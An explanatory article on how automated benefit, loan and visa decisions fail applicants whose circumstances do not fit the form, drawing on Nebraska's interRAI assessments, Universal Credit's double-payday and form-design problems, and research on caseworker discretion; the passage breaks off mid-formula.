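# Automated decisions on benefits, loans and visas when an applicant's situation does not fit the form

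## How an application becomes a record and a record becomes a decision

Benefit agencies, lenders and immigration offices receive more applications than their staff could assess one at a time, so they ask every applicant for the same facts, store the answers in a fixed format, and use software to work out part or all of the result. This is fast, and people who give the same answers get the same treatment. It works less well when the form has no place for a circumstance that matters to the decision.

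Doug Straub, a 45-year-old in Lincoln, Nebraska, cannot speak, walk or control his movements. In 2025 a state assessor completed a standard questionnaire about him to determine how much care he would receive under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The assessor marked wandering, verbal abuse and outbursts of anger as "not present". Doug cannot wander, so that answer was accurate, but someone who could wander and never does would get the same answer. The state then moved him from its "high" funding tier to "intermediate", which cut the money for his day programme by about half, and later rejected his family's appeal, according to *Benefits slashed*, a spring 2026 news report by Nebraska's Flatwater Free Press. It is unclear whether those answers caused the cut. Doug had the most severe scores for daily living and cognition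 elsewhere in the assessment, and when the family's lawyer asked whether the points in dispute would put him back in the high tier, officials said no.

### The steps from application to appeal

Systems of this kind mostly follow the same steps: application, record, checks against other databases, a rule or model, decision, notice, appeal. The intake schema is the fixed set of fields, permitted values and units in which staff or applicants must record an application. The record is the information about one applicant stored in this schema, and it is all that the automated part of the system can use.

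*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes a simple example, Dutch child benefit, from research done in 2015 and 2016. Parents register a birth with their municipality. The municipal register sends the child's details to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit, and software there prepares an application. The parents check it, and in a standard case they do nothing else. In 2014 software alone then made the decision in 77% of cases. A civil servant handled the rest, either because the system had tagged the case as a fraud risk or because the family had some connection abroad and the databases held too little about it. Since both reasons depended on the data, software would still have decided the case of a family whose circumstances were unusual but whose record was complete and ordinary. The bank also passes the outcome to another agency, whose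 computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

Nebraska's assessment has the same steps, but staff do far more work before a record exists. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) describes the procedure. Assessors first read existing records, such as psychological evaluations, medication records and incident reports. They then interview the participant, relatives and carers, and answer standard questions, each of which covers a fixed period: three days for things that happen often, seven for things that may not happen daily, thirty for broader patterns, and longer for some kinds of trauma or risk. Software combines the answers into scales and uses them to place the person in a group with similar needs. Each group has a case-mix index, which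 is the expected cost of support relative to that of the average participant, whose index is 1.0. The state divides the index into budget tiers. Doug Straub's index of 1.06 falls in the Intermediate tier, which runs from 0.76 to 1.23.

The tool, interRAI, comes from an international network of researchers, and Nebraska has used it for people with developmental disabilities since July 2025. Of the 4,570 people the state had reassessed by May 2026, 2,433 (53%) stayed in their funding tier, 1,105 (24%) moved up and 785 (17%) moved down.

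The notice tells the applicant the result and starts the time limit for an appeal. Doug's father had to appeal within ten days for his son to keep the old level of funding in the meantime. By the end of January 2026, Flatwater Free Press found, the department had closed 107 appeals over the new assessments without reversing any of its decisions. It upheld 61, and the other 46 appeals were dismissed or withdrawn, some after staff had adjusted the assessment before the hearing. In Britain, regulations give claimants the right to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal, as the barristers' magazine Counsel notes, but that explanation can only account for the facts that reached the record.

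### Rules, scores and language models

Systems turn a record into a result in several ways. A fixed rule is a set of if-then conditions written in advance. Dutch child benefit, for example, requires the child to be under 18, and the amount changes at the ages of 6 and 12. A statistical score is a number that a model gives a new case based on patterns in past cases. Since about 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model trained on past fraudulent claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. The model gives each new claim a risk score, and staff review the claims above a threshold. Nebraska's index is between the two, because researchers derived it from large sets of assessments but the state applies it as a fixed table.

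Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* that neither rules nor trained models can reflect on a new feature of a case at the moment of decision. They acknowledge that engineers can rewrite a rule or retrain a model after a mistake, and that a model's decision boundaries can follow very complicated data.

A language model, which learns from large amounts of text and responds in text, can also process a letter in the applicant's own words. But if an agency uses it only to fill in the existing fields, any information that doesn't fit them is still lost.

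Automated systems also differ in who makes the final decision. With a decision aid, such as the British fraud model, software supplies a flag, a score or a proposal and an official decides. In a fully automated decision, no official looks at the case before the notice goes out. The difference can be small in practice. By the early 1980s, officials in the Dutch student grants office were formally responsible for every award, but their work had shrunk to pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. The distinction is also unclear in British law. The Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions, with a human presumed to be responsible for the computers. Parliament agreed to this arrangement long before anyone considered using machine learning for these decisions.

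### Why front-line officials have discretion

Before this software existed, the person who applied the rules also met the applicant. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, called such workers street-level bureaucrats, a term researchers still use. They are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. Welfare workers, police officers, teachers and judges all qualify. Lipsky argued that their decisions, added together, effectively are the policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

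Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion survives even though managers keep trying to remove it. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme of instructions. Some tasks call for observation and judgement about a person, because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and leads clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which helps to make the welfare state legitimate. Lipsky added that piling up rules does not reliably limit discretion, since welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could only apply them selectively.

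He recognised that heavy caseloads pushed officials towards mass processing, and that the discretion that let them respond to unusual circumstances also let them favour some applicants. When the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule in 1968 to racially integrate its housing projects, staff who wanted to look after their traditional tenants used the rule's exceptions to do so, and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies.

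### From the street to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how some large Dutch agencies lost most of their street-level officials, using student grants as its main case. Officials originally judged each student's talent and need, often knew the students, and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Once, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

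The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step forced it to standardise the step before. A template for decision letters needs a fixed list of possible decisions, and that list determines which facts the agency must collect, so it can standardise the collecting too. This is roughly how an intake schema can develop without anyone choosing it as a policy. A 1986 statute then set out in detail how to assess applications. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

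Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still handle individual cases but a computer directs their work. From about 1996, the grants agency was moving towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which applicants enter their own data, agencies exchange it, and software handles the transaction. The remaining staff design and maintain systems, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

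Automation shifts discretion to the system's designers, who decide once for everybody what counts as income or what a vague word in the statute means, and who never meet an applicant. Their decision can be legally wrong. For example, one agency built its reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into its software, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

Automated decisions are not influenced by an official seeing an applicant arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies that found better legal quality where expert systems supported the whole decision. In the same research, most errors occurred where the system supported only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. The disadvantage is for people with unusual cases. Under the old Dutch procedure for speeding, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing might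 get a smaller fine from the prosecutor. After 1990 the law no longer allowed a reduction, and the collecting agency had no means of granting one. Bovens and Zouridis regard this as a new kind of arbitrariness, caused by rigidity instead of bias.

They limited the argument to what they call decision-making factories, agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. Even for these agencies, later research supports it only in part. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 finding by Jorna and Wagenaar that officials in system-level agencies keep some freedom of interpretation, which the technology conceals. An official who cannot change the rule can still influence what goes into the computer. Pääkkönen and colleagues generalise this point, drawing on the sociologist Michel Crozier to argue that strict rules push human judgement towards the areas the rules leave uncertain. In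 Nebraska, one such area is the interview, where an assessor has to turn somebody's daily life into a few permitted answers. The state has since written manuals to make interviewing and scoring more consistent.

### Misfits, errors and close calls

A misfit case is an application in which the record has no way to express a fact that bears on the decision. The decision can then be wrong even if every field is correct. Let *x* stand for all the facts about a person that the law treats as relevant, *s(x)* for the record that results when everyone fills in the schema correctly, and *f* for the rule or model that produces the decision, *f(s(x))*. If two people differ in a fact that should change the outcome but have identical records, the system must give them the same decision, which is wrong for at least one of them. Improving *f* cannot help, because the records do not contain the difference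 between them.

A benefits form may ask whether a claimant shows a certain behaviour but have no place to record that they are too disabled to show it. A borrower may live comfortably on one harvest payment a year, but the loan form has room only for a monthly wage. A visa applicant may come from a place that no longer issues the document whose number the form requires.

Records can also be wrong for other reasons, which need other remedies. In a data-entry error, the schema has the right value but somebody enters a different one. Susan Browne, the mother of two profoundly disabled men in Nebraska, found that the assessment described her sons as able to eat and use the bathroom with minimal supervision, when they need constant help with both. The questionnaire has an option for total dependence. Errors can also occur later in the process. In September 2026, two parents who work in mental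 health told a state committee that officials had made typing mistakes when copying the case-mix table (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*). By their calculation, the mistakes could give one participant nearly $68,000 too much and another the same amount too little. The department said it would review the concerns.

A close call is a case near a threshold. Will Safranek's index was 1.23, and 1.24 would have put him in the high tier. His father listed 49 issues and errors in the assessment, and the department changed several answers, but the index did not change.

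Some complaints are about the rule itself. Nancy Enstrom said officials had told her that her daughter would be in the advanced tier if she did not live at home. If so, the record included where her daughter lived, and Enstrom disagrees with the weight the state gives that fact. A lawsuit on behalf of Nicholas Bessey, described in Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026), complains that the assessment led to a cut without any change in his condition. Such a cut does not prove that the assessment failed to fit the person's situation. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services says of such cuts in general that many people kept the same score for years under the previous tool, and that nobody had a reason to request a new assessment when needs fell. Some of the old tiers may have been out of date.

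Nebraska's supervisors now review every assessment that lowers a person's tier. They check that documents support the answers, that the answers reflect the person's circumstances and that staff followed the procedure. Such a review could well have caught the mistakes about Susan Browne's sons. The "not present" entered for wandering in Doug Straub's assessment would pass the same review, because it is true.

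## How the facts of a case get lost between the person and the form

Nebraska's questionnaire had no answer for a man too disabled to wander. Forms lose facts in other ways too, and most of them occur in Universal Credit, Britain's monthly benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Claimants have challenged its design in court, and *You reap what you code*, a June 2023 study by Rosie Mears and Sophie Howes for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, describes in detail how the online claim form and the calculation work. The study draws on interviews, the department's internal guidance and reports that welfare advisers send to the charity. The advisers' reports show what can go wrong and how, but not how often, because advisers mostly see people who already have a problem.

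### Two paydays in one month

In 2017 Danielle Johnson, a single mother, found work as a dinner lady at a school, which paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. Jobcentre staff told her to claim Universal Credit immediately, so she applied on 31 August, the day before the job began. That date set her assessment period, the month over which the Department for Work and Pensions calculates an award, so hers ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next.

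When the last day of a month fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the school paid Johnson early, and the money arrived in a period that already contained the previous month's salary. The department takes earnings from the reports that employers send to the tax authority with each payment, and it counts them by date. Its software therefore treated her as having earned double in one month and nothing in the next, so it cut her award and then raised it again.

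The rise does not make up for the cut. People who are responsible for children, or whose health limits their work, can earn a fixed amount each month before their award falls. This is the work allowance. Above it, the award falls by a fixed share of each extra pound, called the taper. Let *M* be the maximum award, *E* the monthly pay, *A* the work allowance and *t* the taper, with *E* larger than *A*. A month with one salary gives an award of *M* − *t*(*E* − *A*), so two ordinary months give

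2*M* − 2*t*(*E* − *A*).

If both salaries fall in the first month, the award is *M* − *t*(2*E* − *A*) for that month and *M* for the second. The total is 2*M* − 2*tE* + *tA*, which is *tA* less than if one salary had fallen in each month. The claimant uses only one allowance, because there are no earnings in the second month to set the other against.

The government's *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* put the allowance at £427 a month for people whose award includes housing costs and £710 for those whose award does not. The taper is 55%, so each double payday costs £234.85 or £390.50. For a claimant with a maximum award of £1,300, a salary of £900 and help with housing costs, the two months look like this:

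| | One salary in each month | Both salaries in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings counted in month 1 | £900.00 | £1,800.00 |
| Award for month 1 | £1,039.85 | £544.85 |
| Earnings counted in month 2 | £900.00 | £0.00 |
| Award for month 2 | £1,039.85 | £1,300.00 |
| Awards for both months | £2,079.70 | £1,844.85 |

If the first month's award would fall below zero, the claimant gets nothing in that month and *M* in the other, because the department does not pay negative amounts. The loss is then *M* − 2*t*(*E* − *A*), which is always less than *tA*, and the claimant can even gain. Someone with a maximum award of £700 and a salary of £1,200 would normally get £549.70 over two months, but gets £700 when both salaries fall in the same month.

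Johnson and three other single mothers challenged the system. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) includes a calendar for 2018. A claimant with Johnson's dates would have had three periods with two salaries and four with none. The allowance was then £192 and the taper 63%, so each unused allowance cost the claimant about £121, and the four together cost about £484 over the year. Johnson put her own loss at £500.

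The swings in payments did as much harm as the lost money. Claire Woods, one of the four, received £64 in one month and more than £1,000 in several others. She turned down a promotion because two of the higher salaries in one assessment period would have reduced her award to nothing. Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind on her rent and used a food bank. The mothers had no practical way to change their assessment dates or paydays. If a claimant closed a claim and opened another within six months, the department kept the old assessment period, and the employers they asked would not run a separate payroll for a few people.

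### The ruling and the repair

In 2019 a lower court had found for the mothers because it read the regulations as letting the department adjust earnings when a payment clearly related to a different period. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading. The same rule covers sales staff with half-yearly bonuses and tradesmen who get a lump sum at the end of a job, and under the lower court's reading officials would have had to decide which month each payment belonged to. Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, accepted that the government had drafted the rule to avoid this, so that a computer could do the calculation.

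Rose still ruled against the government, because no reasonable minister would have refused to make an exception for people in the mothers' position. The department's witnesses had said that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a case by hand took about an hour and a half. Correcting one case for each of the perhaps 85,000 claimants affected would have taken some 127,500 hours. The department also argued that any simple system produces hard cases. Rose agreed that some lines have to be arbitrary, such as a minimum age of 18, but this problem affected people on an ordinary monthly salary, came back several times a year, and was predictable from a calendar. She saw no reason why programmers could not make the system recognise a payday that coincided with the end of an assessment period. The department had already amended the regulations many times without,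 in her words, "fatally upsetting the computer". In the case note *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers calls the double counting an arbitrary consequence of the system's design.

The government changed the rule with *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), which took effect on 16 November 2020. If someone on regular monthly pay has two payments reported in one assessment period, an official "may" now count one of them in a different period. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the aim was to count only one set of earnings in each period for people on calendar-monthly pay. The change does not cover other pay cycles. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so about once a year two fall in the same assessment period and the award drops.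 That person does not lose a work allowance, however, because every assessment period lasts at least 28 days and so contains at least one payday.

At first officials moved a payment only if the claimant noticed the problem and asked, and the department did not tell claimants they could ask. Since August 2021 software has flagged double payments to a case manager, who makes the change. The department had meant to automate the whole correction but found that a quarter of cases were not straightforward. This gives some support to its warning in court that a solution that seemed sensible might have hidden defects, although the other three-quarters were as simple as Rose had supposed.

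The repair appears to have worked for most people, according to Child Poverty Action Group, but the charity was still hearing of failures in May 2023. In one case the software created no task because the claimant had already had a double payment, so a second one did not count as unusual. Another claimant lost her whole award four times.

The new regulations also did not cover earlier months. A hospital records assistant, known as JN, had claimed on a Tuesday in January 2020, and her employer paid her on the last Wednesday of each month. The department paid her nothing for four assessment periods that year. In *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), Judge Wright of the Upper Tribunal held that those decisions were unlawful even though the department had made them under the old rules, and ordered it to decide them again.

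### Boxes that nobody may leave empty

Claimants must answer each question on the online Universal Credit claim form before moving on, including one about bank details. The law does not require a bank account for entitlement, since the details only affect how the department pays. But a claimant without an account cannot finish the form in the ordinary way, and entitlement normally starts on the day the claimant submits it.

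Child Poverty Action Group found that people can claim without a bank account. The software checks that the account number and sort code belong to the same bank, but after three failed attempts it accepts generic details, which the form does not mention. Claimants who cannot open an account can also phone a helpline, where staff should tell them to use a friend's account for the first payment or collect the money in cash. A Ukrainian woman who knew none of this read on the government's website that she needed an account, so she waited until she had one to claim, nine days after arriving in Britain. At 2026–27 rates, nine days of the basic allowance for a single person aged 25 or over come to about £126.

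From March 2022 to February 2023, about one claimant in five lost at least a day's benefit between starting the form and submitting it, and 4% lost 15 days or more. These figures include all causes of delay. Some people thought they had finished before they had submitted the form, because the submit button appears only after the last question and the declaration.

On the paper forms for earlier benefits, a claimant could leave the bank section empty and fill it in later without losing the original claim date. The Universal Credit regulations still contain this protection, allowing at least a month to correct a "defective claim". But the department told an advisory committee that it was "almost impossible" to make a defective claim, because nobody can submit an incomplete form.

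Applicants can leave boxes empty on a paper form, but the agency can send it back. In late 2019, US Citizenship and Immigration Services began rejecting asylum applications with any blank box. It soon extended the policy to petitions for U visas, which are for victims of crime who help the authorities. An applicant with no middle name could get the whole application back for leaving that box empty, as could someone with three siblings who left the space for a fourth blank. The agency wanted applicants to write "none" or "N/A" instead.

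An empty box can mean that the question does not apply, that the applicant does not know the answer, or that the applicant missed it. A person can usually tell what a blank middle name means, and the blank has no bearing on whether someone qualifies for asylum. Rejecting applications over such blanks still did harm, because people generally have to apply for asylum within a year of arriving, and an application that the agency had sent back did not count as filed. In November 2020, applicants filed a class action, *Vangala v. USCIS*, in a federal court in California. The agency stopped applying the policy the following month, and in a 2021 settlement it agreed to let people whose forms it had rejected keep their original filing date.

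### Questions that are missing

Other facts are lost because the form has no question about them. Single people under 35 without children who rent privately usually get help with rent only at the rate for a room in a shared home. The law exempts several groups, including people on certain disability benefits, young adults who have left local authority care, and people who have spent three months in homeless accommodation with support. The claim form has no questions about these exemptions. Staff see a list of them on screen when they check housing costs, but the department confirmed to Child Poverty Action Group that it relies on claimants to say that they are exempt.

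Someone who once lived in a hostel has no particular reason to think this affects their rent now. One adviser reported that a 29-year-old woman who had moved out of supported homeless accommodation received the lower rate and built up more than £2,000 of arrears. A man on a disability benefit got his rate corrected, but the case manager told him to leave a note in his online account every month to prompt staff to correct it again.

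The law can extend a claim back by up to a month, for example if a disability prevented someone from applying earlier, but the form also has no field for the date from which a person wants to claim. The department nevertheless argued that the date was part of the claim, so anyone who asked for an earlier one after the decision was too late. The parents of an autistic young man challenged this, and in 2022 three Upper Tribunal judges rejected the argument, holding that he could ask for the earlier date afterwards because nobody had asked him about it before. In mid-2023 the department had permission to appeal and still had not added the question to the form.

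The department has good reason to keep the form short. Several claimants told the researchers that Universal Credit was easier to apply for than older benefits, and one said this was because it had fewer questions. Mears and Howes accept that nobody should have to answer dozens of irrelevant questions. They argue that the department could ask everyone a few general questions and ask detailed questions only when those answers make them relevant. When a claimant in social housing has a spare room and a child on a disability benefit, the software already adds a follow-up question about whether the family needs the extra bedroom. Private tenants in the same situation do not get this question, though the department said in 2022 it would extend it to everyone at some point.

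### One child and the rest of the household

Universal Credit includes an amount for each eligible child, which in 2026–27 is £303.94 a month, or £351.88 for a first child born before April 2017. The department checks that the children exist, live with the claimant and, for older teenagers, are in education. But the software only allows staff to verify the claimant's declaration as a whole, so if evidence for one child is missing, they cannot approve the others.

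In one case that reached Child Poverty Action Group, a mother with cancer declared three children, aged 10, 14 and 19, who had joined her in Britain in June 2022. The eldest could not get a college place before the new school year, so she had no evidence of his education. By November she had received nothing for any of the three, and her help with rent was still at the single-person rate. A household with no verified children can also lose its work allowance, worth up to £390.50 a month at current rates.

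Another mother recorded the wrong rate of disability benefit for one of her four children, though the correct rate would not have changed her award. The department sent her a message asking her to correct the error, but she missed it because English was not her first language, and she was underpaid by about £1,500 a month for three months.

The department told the charity in February 2023 that this was "a design issue rather than a policy or legal decision", which its design team would have to prioritise. In the meantime it advised claimants to declare the children they had evidence for and add the others later. Many claimants and officials did not know about this advice. Following it is also risky, because staff may treat a child added later as a change reported late and refuse to pay for the earlier months.

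Some rules treat a household as one unit. Both members of a couple must accept a list of commitments before either can receive Universal Credit, and advisers report that some families lost their claim because one partner did not realise this. A clearer form would help those families. The law does set that requirement, though, whereas no law makes a 10-year-old's entitlement depend on her brother's college place.

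### What goes into "other"

Designers often add an "other" option for unusual answers. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, including the international list of diseases and causes of death, Bowker and Star (1999) call such options residual categories. They noted that "other" can usefully record that somebody was unsure, where a forced choice would look more precise than it was, but that people in a hurry overuse it. When very different cases share the same code, anyone who works from the codes alone can't tell them apart.

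Facts can get lost even when a form has a free-text box beside the "other" option, as happened in Universal Credit. When someone's partner or child is awarded a disability benefit, the household may qualify for more money. Because decisions on disability benefits can take a very long time, the law dates the increase from the start of the disability benefit, however late the claimant reports the award. To apply the increase to past months, a case manager has to refer the case to an official called a decision maker. The software has no task for this situation. According to Child Poverty Action Group, staff use one named "Refer to a decision maker (late reporting of a change)", select "other reason" and explain in a text box.

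The explanation reaches the decision maker, but under a heading for a different rule. Claimants who report an ordinary change late need a good reason and have at most 13 months to do so. In April 2022 an adviser described a couple who had been on Universal Credit since 2018. One partner had just won a disability benefit backdated to November 2018, which entitled the couple to an extra amount for the other as carer (£209.34 a month in 2026–27). Staff added it from the current month but refused the previous three years, citing the 13-month limit for ordinary changes. Mears and Howes suggest that the name of the task partly explains such mistakes, though this is an inference from the wording. The department said in 2021 that there was no underlying technical fault and that staff had guidance.

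Details can also get lost under "other" when the department reports its decision. A claimant's monthly statement combines student loans, grants and pensions into one deduction, "other income". Staff work out student income by hand, and must leave out certain grants and spread the rest over the right number of months. One student had £1,200 deducted every month. Her adviser found that staff had included a payment they should have ignored, divided the year's money by 12 instead of 11, and left out a monthly exemption of £110. The errors cost her £545 a month, and she could not have found them from the single figure on her statement.

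### Records that pass every check

Before the Johnson case, the regulations let officials set aside an employer's report if it was wrong, late or missing. The four mothers tried to rely on this provision, but Rose rejected their argument because their employers' information was accurate and on time. In its guidance, the tax authority told employers who paid early to report the contractual payday instead of the actual one. If the employers had followed this guidance, claimants whose contracts named the last day of the month would have avoided the double counting, which happened because they reported the actual date.

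The entry for the mother with three children was also accurate, since evidence for the eldest was missing. The Ukrainian woman's claim had a complete set of answers, a working account and a correct submission date. An official would not learn from those fields that she had been in the country for nine days without claiming because she believed she could not.

Carers have a similar problem even though the department already has the relevant fact. Someone who looks after a severely disabled person may receive Carer's Allowance, a separate benefit that the department deducts from Universal Credit as income. The same person is entitled to the carer amount within Universal Credit. But if the Carer's Allowance starts after the Universal Credit claim, the software makes the deduction and does not add the carer amount unless the claimant separately reports being a carer. One adviser said it took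 nine months to correct this for a client. The monthly statement does not list amounts that a claimant might be missing, so few people would notice. In June 2022 the minister responsible said that there was no quick solution.

People who give up on the form leave even less of a record. In the year to February 2023, about a third of the 2.9 million registrations for Universal Credit did not lead to a submitted claim. When Child Poverty Action Group asked how many people had abandoned the form, and at which stage, the department replied that it had not commissioned regular reporting on this.

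## What a caseworker does with a case that fits no category

Universal Credit's software had the dates and amounts of Danielle Johnson's pay and counted two salaries in one month. An official who talked to her could have quickly learned that she had one job with a monthly salary. The official's next step would be less obvious, because the people who wrote the rule had not planned for her situation.

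### Refining the rule before or after the decision

*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) compares how officials and software handle unforeseen situations. A police officer, teacher or benefits official can recognise that a situation is new. The official then considers the policy's purpose and the consequences of each possible decision, and adjusts the line between yes and no before deciding. That decision also guides the next similar case.

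With a trained model, engineers set the line between approval and refusal in advance by training the model on past cases, and the software puts each new case on one side of it. If the result is wrong, the engineers may find out when somebody appeals or a newspaper reports it, and they can then retrain the model. By then it may have treated thousands of other people the same way. Alkhatib and Bernstein call this a "loop-and-a-half delay".

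One of their examples is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested because the company had acted against photographs of them breastfeeding. Facebook changed the policy to allow such photographs, but its moderators then faced cases the new policy did not settle, such as photographs in which the baby was not feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The moderators debated these cases as they came up, looking for a reason to justify each answer, and decided what to allow on that basis. Facebook later began using software to detect nudity. The software removes several of these kinds of photograph based on what it learned from earlier examples, without anyone considering whether they should be allowed.

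Facebook's own staff changed the original policy only after people complained, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Still, unlike a classifier of this kind, a moderator can stop at an odd photograph before deciding.

Engineers can send a case to a person when the model's confidence is low, as Alkhatib and Bernstein recommend. But models are often confident about unusual cases too. On websites that pay people for small tasks, software that checks each answer against other workers' answers cannot distinguish an original answer from a wrong one. Collecting more data helps little when a combination of circumstances is very rare, because a dataset ten times larger might contain only one more example.

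Misfit cases are harder still because the important fact is missing from the record, whereas Facebook's software at least had the photograph. Unlike the software, the official can refine the rule and gather more facts.

### How officials make a case fit

The simplest way to get more facts is to ask another question or another person. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes the work of Danish caseworkers who help unemployed people into work. Before a meeting, a caseworker pieces together the person's situation from colleagues' memos, trade union paperwork and doctors' reports, which earlier research had found spread over more than 20 computer systems. In a Danish family department, caseworkers who got stuck on a difficult case asked their colleagues instead of relying on their own judgement.

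An official can also interpret a question by its purpose. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in deciding whether American defendants stay in jail before trial. In Virginia, pretrial officers interview defendants and fill in a form that produces a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. One item is whether the defendant has a job, which the training defines as working 20 hours a week or being the main carer for a child or adult. One officer said he did not care whether the defendant had tax papers for the work, because he thought the question was about whether the defendant's time had some structure.

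When none of the available options fits a case, staff may choose the nearest one and explain the difference in a note. Universal Credit case managers do this with backdated disability awards, but the next official may follow the chosen option and not the note. Virginia has a more formal procedure. An officer who disagrees with the recommendation can override it but must give the court written reasons.

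Finally, staff can work around the software by changing what they enter until it produces the result they want. Riley found that pretrial officers did this too, and that some of these changes left no digital trace.

### Repair work in child welfare

Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe such workarounds. Over two years at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, they observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The agency has to use a 104-item assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). Its designers meant it to help the people around a child share information and plan care. The state now also feeds the answers into software that recommends mental health services, chooses a level of foster home from one to five, and calculates how much the foster parents receive.

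The assessment covers the child's behaviour over the past 30 days, and staff repeat it every six months. One child became severely ill with manic depression every year around the holiday season, and one of the foster parents had to give up work to care for the child full-time. The staff knew the illness was coming, but the form had no place for symptoms that had not started yet. "So we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs," a member of staff told the researchers.

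Saxena and Guha call this repair work, meaning the extra labour of restoring a process that the software has disrupted. It falls on case managers who already handle about 20 cases each.

Staff also changed scores for reasons that had less to do with any one child. The basic payment was low and foster homes were scarce, so staff exaggerated children's needs to keep foster parents from giving up. Some foster parents demanded the rate they had received for a previous child. When a child improved, the score and the payment both fell, which one supervisor saw as a punishment for good care. If the software recommended a residential centre that was full, staff changed the scores to justify a group home or foster home that was not equipped for the child. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to change scores without raising suspicion.

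According to Saxena and Guha, these edits sent some children to services they did not need, and the data stopped reflecting children's real needs. Anyone who later used those records to plan services or train a model would be relying on the edited scores. The study cannot show whether the children were better off overall, because it is based on meetings and staff accounts at one agency.

The staff preferred another tool, which the agency had designed itself. Teams discuss a case with experienced colleagues, score it in seven areas such as relationships and the effects of trauma, and link the scores to written notes. If a score keeps falling, the team consults a clinical supervisor. Since no payment depends on the score, staff have little reason to inflate it. To make the tool work, the agency had to invest heavily in training and add a new set of meetings.

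### The case against discretion

The result for an applicant can depend on which official takes the case. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. In a summary of his book *When the State Meets the Street* for the website Rorotoko, he writes that the public expects front-line officials to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to individuals, and that these demands often conflict. For example, when a client starts to talk about a painful personal problem and the waiting room is full, the official has to choose between listening and moving on. Zacka argues that many officials cope by putting one demand ahead of the others, often without realising it, which he calls moral specialisation. If the official puts efficiency first, an applicant whose case fits no category may never get to mention the fact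 missing from the form.

Officials also interpret the same field differently. A pretrial manager in another state told Riley that the state agency had instructed counties to use the fields in whatever way made most sense to them. She called this "nuts", because it made the counties' data impossible to compare.

Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge this, citing American insurance guidelines that rated racially integrated neighbourhoods as less safe than white ones. Officials can also be unfair without meaning to. Women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions, so a teacher who waives a course requirement for anyone who asks will tend to favour men. The evidence on race is mixed. Riley cites studies in which judges' overrides of risk scores more often favoured white defendants, and child welfare research in which staff overrides reduced racial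 disparities.

Another objection is that officials may use much less judgement than their defenders suppose. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) examined how caseworkers in St. Louis, Missouri, placed homeless households between 2007 and 2014, when they had no explicit formula to follow. The two main options were emergency shelter and transitional housing, which provides more support and generally does more to prevent a return to homelessness. The researchers trained models to predict each placement from 34 facts in the household's record and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random household that received a service above a random one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

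| Model | Emergency shelter | Transitional housing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with at most four levels | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Larger model combining many trees | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Caseworkers were therefore consistent, and a model could reproduce most of their decisions from the record alone, but they did not treat men and women equally. In the simple decision tree, a man with a monthly income of up to $666.50 would get transitional housing if he had called the homelessness hotline before or was under 23, while a woman would get it only if she was under 19. The researchers suggest that men may have had more problems such as addiction or poor mental health.

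The simple tree mispredicted the caseworkers' decision in 3,065 of 12,546 cases, nearly a quarter, and the researchers treat these as uses of discretion. They looked closely at two groups, both less vulnerable than average for households with the same prediction. In the first, 688 households received transitional housing although the tree predicted a shelter. The researchers estimate that they benefited more than random groups of the same size would have. In the second, 749 households went to a shelter instead of the predicted transitional housing, and did not lose significantly more than a random group. The caseworkers had no access to these estimates, so this is good evidence for their judgement. It is weaker evidence about misfit cases, because the larger model could use the same 34 facts to predict many of the departures. Much of what the study counts as discretion was probably a more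 complicated use of information already in the record.

Scarcity can make even a fair-minded official inconsistent. In *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026), the same researchers model an official who can make only a limited number of exceptions. With τ cases left, including the present one, and *k* exceptions, the official should make an exception if the gain is at least

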